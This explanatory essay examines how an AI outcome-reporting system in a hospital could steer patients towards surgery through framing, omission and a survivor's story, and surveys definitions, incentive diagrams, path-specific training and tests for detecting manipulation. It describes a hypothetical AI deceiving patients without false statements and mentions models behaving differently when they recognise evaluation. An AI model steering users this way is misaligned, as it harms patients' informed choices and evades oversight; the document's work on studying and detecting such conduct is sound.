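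The review's most relevant measure is whether informed patients chose what fitted their values. They were 75% more likely to do so with an aid, though the evidence is only of moderate certainty. The figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% of patients to 35%, or from 40% to 70%. Because these trials compare having an aid with not having one, they show that careful presentation helps people but don't identify the best layout, and a well-informed patient can still have been nudged.

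*Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials, found that men who used an aid knew more but were not significantly more or less likely to be screened. That is the result one would hope for from an aid that doesn't push, although the evidence was of low quality. The aids could also have pushed some men towards screening and others away from it, leaving the total unchanged.

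*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), co-written by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, gives similar advice to scientists who address the public. The rules are to inform rather than persuade, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about misinformation in advance. The Communication Initiative summarises the aim as helping people understand and decide without leading them to a particular decision.

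*Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) reports that people trust balanced information more. This is encouraging, but a system rewarded for trust could learn to look balanced without being balanced.

### The objection that no presentation is neutral

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that influence is unavoidable. In a cafeteria, for example, the dishes have to be in some order, and the order affects what people eat. They conclude that whoever arranges the food may as well arrange it so that people are better off by their own judgement. By the same reasoning, the hospital should choose whichever wording leads patients to the better treatment.

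They are right that every layout has some effect, but their conclusion requires knowing which choice is better for the person. Here that depends on how much this patient minds complications. A system can also avoid steering, even though it has some influence, by choosing how to report the outcomes for reasons other than which choice the report will produce.

One such ground is how well people reason with the report. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices between bets, and 73% picked a combination that gave a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% picked the combination that gave a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better in every respect. When 86 other people saw the bets already combined, all of them chose the better one. Showing the combined bets strongly influenced people's choices by letting them see what they were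 choosing.

Showing both frames answers the objection most directly. If the report says "80 of 100 alive, 20 dead", the patient can focus on either number. Zhang and colleagues found that this works on language models, but that is only weak evidence that it works on patients. One of the two numbers also has to come first, and the order may itself influence the patient.

The hospital can also fix the format before anyone knows the predictions. The system then can't report survival rates for treatments it favours and death rates for the others, or switch to relative risks when the absolute ones look small. Most of the steering would come from searching for the most persuasive wording, and a fixed format prevents that search.

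An early version of the IPDAS checklist recommended letting users choose the format. A patient who finds percentages confusing could ask for counts, and one who wants to see deaths first could say so. It is safest for the AI to ask before showing the figures, so that users don't switch between formats until they find a comforting one. There also needs to be a default, which most people will probably keep. The choice should change only the presentation, because AI assistants tend to leave out critical facts when they know a user prefers short answers.

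### How a fixed format can favour one treatment

A standard format can favour one treatment every time, even if nobody chose it for that effect. In the lung cancer figures, survival is higher with radiation after one year and with surgery after five, so a form that always prints only one of these figures favours whichever treatment is ahead at that point. Life expectancy, the other measure in the 1982 study, made surgery look better, as five-year survival does. Any of these three measures would be a reasonable standard to adopt before seeing the data.

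Smaller decisions have the same effect. If the hospital rounds every figure to the nearest 10%, survival stays at 80% and 70%, but complications become 20% for surgery and 0% for the drug. If it draws survival as bars on an axis that starts at 60%, surgery's bar is twice as tall as the drug's. If the axis starts at zero, surgery's bar is one-seventh taller, which matches the actual difference in survival.

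Some of these biases cancel out across users if the system varies the format at random. Suppose that patients are 6 percentage points more likely to choose a treatment when it is listed first. If surgery is always listed first, six more patients in every hundred will choose it than if the drug were always first. If the order is random for each patient, neither treatment is chosen more often overall because of its position, though each patient may still be swayed by the order they see. The form has to print the figures for both time horizons instead of picking one at random, because patients shown only the one-year figures would lack information that others had.

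Before the hospital has data on how its layout affects patients' choices, it can pick one without regard to that effect. This becomes harder once it learns from its records that more patients choose surgery with the current layout than would with an equally clear alternative. Whether it keeps the layout or replaces it, it now knows how the decision will affect patients' choices. It can still avoid deciding by that effect if it wrote down in advance what would justify a change, such as more patients being able to repeat all four figures correctly.

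## Testing whether a report informs or manipulates

A patient who reads a survivor's story can't tell from the text why it was included. A system may have picked it to get them to choose surgery, or a doctor may have put it in every leaflet years ago. A test therefore needs evidence beyond the text, and which evidence depends on what counts as manipulation.

The hospital system that isn't allowed to lie sends patients the survivor's story to maximise survival. It can't tell two groups of patients apart. After seeing the full table, those who count complications as a loss of 40 points (40-point patients) would still choose surgery, while those who count them as a loss of 90 (90-point patients) would choose the drug.

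### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four things that a definition of manipulation might include. The system here has an *incentive* to send the story because the story raises its score. It has *intent* if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, and searching over patients' predicted reactions fits that description. A doctor who put the story in a leaflet without thinking about its effect had no such intent.

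*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The patient can see the story but doesn't know why the system chose it. For *harm*, the paper cites a proposal that an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Compared with the full table, the story doesn't harm a 40-point patient, who has surgery either way, but it lowers a 90-point patient's expected value by 1.7 points.

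The paper finds problems with all four. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a system without one can still manipulate someone by accident. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Deciding which changes in a person are harmful is as much a political question as a technical one. But if every intentional influence counted as manipulation, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulating them.

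The paper treats covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation, because it classes influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. But it is unclear how much a person has to know. The patient may know that an AI wrote the report but not how its developers trained it.

### Deception without a false statement

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others developed for *structural causal games*. These are diagrams that show who decides what, what each player can see and what each player gains. A sender deceives a receiver about a statement if

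- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
- the receiver believes the statement and it is false, and
- the sender does not believe it.

The definition relies only on behaviour. A player believes a statement if they act as though they had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently if they had seen that it was false. A player intends an outcome if they would have been willing to act differently if that outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

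In the paper's example, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, and takes a retreat as a sign of weakness. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type. Retreating suits a weak defender, but it would then be attacked and get only 1 point, while standing firm gets it 2. So it stands firm, and without saying anything, it deceives the attacker into holding back as if the defender were strong.

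The same reasoning applies to the story and the statement "complications are rare after surgery". A 90-point patient who has surgery acts as though the statement were true, but would take the drug if they learned that the complication rate is 15%. The system doesn't believe the statement, since it would send the same story whatever the rate. It sent the story to get the patient to choose surgery, so it deceived this patient even though every sentence in the story was true.

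A 40-point patient would have surgery even after learning about the 15%. By this definition they have no belief about complications, so the system hasn't deceived them, even if they would tell a nurse that complications are rare. The definition also misses influence that doesn't need a false belief. If a surgeon has already told a 90-point patient about the 15% and the story still leads them to choose surgery, the system hasn't deceived them about complications.

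### Reason, trickery and weakness

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

In the strict sense, bypassing reason means influencing someone the way an advertisement does when it works without the viewer noticing. The survivor's story doesn't do this, because the patient reads it and thinks about it. A looser definition counts any hidden influence, but it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which happen in the open and which people still call manipulative. The loosest definition counts every non-rational influence, which would include graphic warnings about smoking.

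On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or too much attention to something that matters less. The story counts as manipulation on this account if the patient dwells on one survivor and gives little thought to the 15 in 100 with complications. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The story also counts as manipulation on his account if the system uses it because a vivid case sways people more than figures do.

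The same story counts as manipulation under some of these definitions but not others. The last column below shows the result for a 90-point patient who knows why the system chose the story but still thinks complications are rare and has surgery.

| Criterion | 40-point patient | 90-point patient | 90-point patient who knows why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
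| Covertness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deception in a causal game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict bypassing of reason | No | No | No |
| Playing on a weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 40-point patients, too, the system chose the report for its effect on their choice, and it would have done the same if surgery had been wrong for them. A hospital that tested only for harm or deception would find nothing wrong in these cases. To find steering, a tester has to examine how the system's reward depends on the patient.

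### The path from report to reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows this dependence as a drawing. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. The hospital's diagram contains this path:

```
report → patient's beliefs → patient's choice → survival → reward
```

Arrows also run into the report from the patient's question and the predictor's forecasts, because the system sees both before it writes.

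An *instrumental control incentive* is a reason to influence something as a means to a reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the formal test. Take the system's best report and keep it fixed. Then give one variable the value it would have had under some other report. If the expected reward changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive over that variable:

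```
E[ reward, with X as it would be after report a ]  ≠  E[ reward ]
```

When lies are forbidden, the hospital system's best report is the story, which leads to 79.7% survival. If patients read the story but chose as they would have after reading the full table, survival would be 75.0%. This 4.7-point difference in expected reward gives the system an incentive to control the patients' choice. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the reward through the variable being controlled.

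Suppose the hospital instead scores the system by how closely the report matches the predictor's probabilities. The report still affects the patient's choice, but the choice no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to steer that choice.

This works only if the diagram is complete. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which introduced the concept, shows that a diagram with a missing causal arrow can give the wrong answer. If the hospital scores reports for accuracy but renews the contract of the supplier whose patients live longest, a diagram of the scoring rule alone would leave out the link between survival and renewal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that training data also matter, because a model can learn manipulative habits by imitating people. In 2023, it reported no known work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

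### Giving no credit for the choice

Farquhar and colleagues propose to train a system as though the path through the user didn't exist. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* rewards the system for its effects along every path except those that run through the delicate part:

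```
score(r) = reward if the system sends r, but the delicate part
           is as it would have been after a default report
```

In the hospital example, the delicate part is the patient's choice. The default could be the full table, and half the patients choose surgery after seeing it. Suppose the reward is the survival percentage plus one point for each correct figure in the report.

| Report | Correct figures | Ordinary score | Score with the choice held at 50% |
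|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 4 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Survival figures only | 2 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Survival figures and a survivor's story | 2 | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| False claim that complications are rare | 0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Complication figures only | 2 | 73.0 | 77.0 |

The survivor's story gets the highest ordinary score. If the user's choice is held fixed, every report gets 75 points for survival, so the system can raise its score only by including more correct figures, and the full table scores highest. Consequence-invariant training also avoids rewarding the system for the effects of its answers, but a path-specific objective removes only the causal paths that the designers specify.

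To use this method, the designers have to draw the right diagram and decide what is delicate. If the report also affects whether patients do their exercises, the designers must decide whether the system should be allowed to improve survival that way. They also need to estimate what would have happened after the default report. If there is only one report and one choice, the hospital could give the full table to some patients and count their choices. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't generally reveal the path-specific effect over a longer conversation, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

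Removing the incentive to influence users also doesn't remove the influence. In a simulation of a website that recommends articles, where users became more interested in whatever they saw, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if accidental influence is harmless, a property the paper calls *stability* and describes as hard to prove.

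It also fails when a system can earn its reward only by informing someone. Sahbane and colleagues built a game in which a sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and a receiver bets on it. The sender usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. A path-specific objective cuts the link between the sender's message and the bet, so the sender could not affect its reward and learned nothing.

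The researchers had more success with a *shield*, a check that rejects any deceptive strategy during training. With the shield, the sender learned the best honest strategy. The shield examines every possible situation, which is easy in a game with six situations but may be impossible in a hospital. An outcome report can avoid this problem because the hospital can compare the report directly with the predictor's probabilities, without waiting to see what the patient does.

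### Changing the goal or the figures

People outside the company that built a system seldom know its full reward, so they have to test how the system behaves. One test is to change the goal it is given and see whether its report changes. The tester keeps the patient, the question and the four predictions the same, but tells the system in half the runs that the hospital wants more patients to survive and in the other half that it wants fewer complications. Each version needs many runs because a model may word the same answer differently every time. If the survivor's story appears in 40 of 100 reports under the survival goal and in 5 of 100 under the complications goal, the goal is affecting what the system includes in its reports.

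The tester can also keep the goal the same and tell the system that patients like this one tend to choose the drug after reading survivors' stories. A system that only informs would send the same report as before.

These tests for outcome reports are inferences from published work. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a definition of an agent, by Zachary Kenton and others, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper suggests that a system that adapts to keep its influence over a person probably plans to have that influence.

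A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. An instruction in a prompt may not displace a goal that the model learned in training. A tester who tries only a few patient profiles may miss a system that steers a small group. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that this Google model is much more aware of being evaluated than an earlier one, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results.

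Swapping the figures can show what a system favours. The tester gives the drug 80% survival and 15% complications, and gives surgery the drug's old figures. A system following a fixed rule would swap the numbers in its report and change nothing else. If the report still describes surgery by its survival rate and the drug by its death rate, the system favours surgery itself. If the flattering description moves to the drug, the system favours whichever treatment keeps more people alive. Invented names for the treatments would prevent the system from detecting that the figures look wrong. This test extends Zhang and colleagues' published test, which reworded the question.

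### Asking the patient

Another test measures whether patients change their choices after learning how the system selected the report. Each patient reads the report and makes a provisional choice. The hospital then explains the selection, for example that the system tried five messages and sent the one that leads the most patients to have surgery, and asks the patient to choose again. A second group reads an equally long neutral notice instead, since some people change their minds whenever they are asked twice. If 97 patients in each group of 100 choose surgery at first, and 70 still do after the explanation but 94 after the neutral notice, the explanation changed 24 choices.

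This procedure is also an inference. The closest published version is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that tells users about an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and judges whether the disclosure helps from the shift in users' beliefs.

The test fits definitions of manipulation based on covertness, because it shows whether the influence depended on the patient's ignorance. But patients can't unread the story, and some may reject a treatment that suits them because they resent being tricked. Asking people whether they felt manipulated is less useful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that they may be wrong about how the system works, and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

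The hospital can also compare what patients believe with the full prediction. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a measure of this kind, *belief misalignment*, which compares a listener's beliefs with the true state of the world, one feature at a time, after each statement by a possibly deceptive speaker. The true state isn't known for a predicted outcome, so the hospital would adapt the measure by comparing patients' beliefs with the predictor's probabilities instead.

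After reading the survivor's story, a patient might guess that surgery has an 85% survival rate and a 3% complication rate, and correctly guess 70% and 2% for the drug. The four guesses are off by an average of 4.25 points, but the direction of the errors matters more. They make surgery look 14.1 points better than the drug to a 90-point patient, when it is actually 1.7 points worse.

This comparison detects omissions as well as lies, because it measures what the patient failed to learn. It doesn't detect a story that sways a patient who knows all four figures, although the patient's second choice, made after an explanation, might reveal that influence. The comparison also requires the predictor's own figures, which the system may misreport.

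### What the laboratories measure

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed company test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro secretly argued for or against a policy, or for one of two investment funds or food supplements. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others to a version with the same secret goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest read cards instead.

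The researchers consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, so they measured tactics and effects separately. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the AI was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other people was associated with more. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate influence.

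The supplement study resembles the patient's choice, since one product worked better and the other had fewer side effects. The model was less effective there than on policy or finance. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. When instructed to manipulate, it changed more people's preferences than either the cards or the model without those instructions. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model less engaging, and that the health cards may have been unusually convincing.

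The study leaves out much of what matters for outcome reports. The researchers looked for eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. None of the eight covers telling a survivor's true story or omitting a complication rate. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compares a biased conversation with biased reading and can't measure how far either one moves people compared with a balanced account.

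Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The framework treats this as a risk of large-scale misuse. A system that nudges patients towards surgery in one hospital would fall well below the threshold.

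OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion and manipulation before release in April 2025 and said it would watch for manipulation afterwards, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI and other companies to argue for things like joining an extremist group. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. This test measures whether a model will manipulate on request, but a model that always refuses could still learn to please patients by telling them only some of the facts.

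### Company rules and Article 5

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the Model Spec also prohibits steering by selective emphasis and forbids developers to present an AI as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda. A system that sent the survivor's story and left out complications would break the rule against selective emphasis, even if every sentence were true.

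OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the document on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false premises, such as a patient's mistaken belief that complications are rare. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another from 29 October, with clearer guidance on subjects including human oversight and personalisation.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts and other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now old, and the judges assessed only the text of the answers, not how the models selected it.

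According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal techniques or exploits vulnerabilities only where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The draft law referred to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes judging purpose by incentive, intent and covertness, so that the word covers systematic patterns but not random accidents. Other laws differ on whether intent matters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

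Article 5 applies to outcome reports only if they meet its requirement of significant harm. A 90-point patient who has surgery because of the survivor's story increases their risk of lasting complications by 13 points, which a court might call significant. A 40-point patient would have chosen the same treatment without the story, so the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though the same system chose the same story for the same reason.
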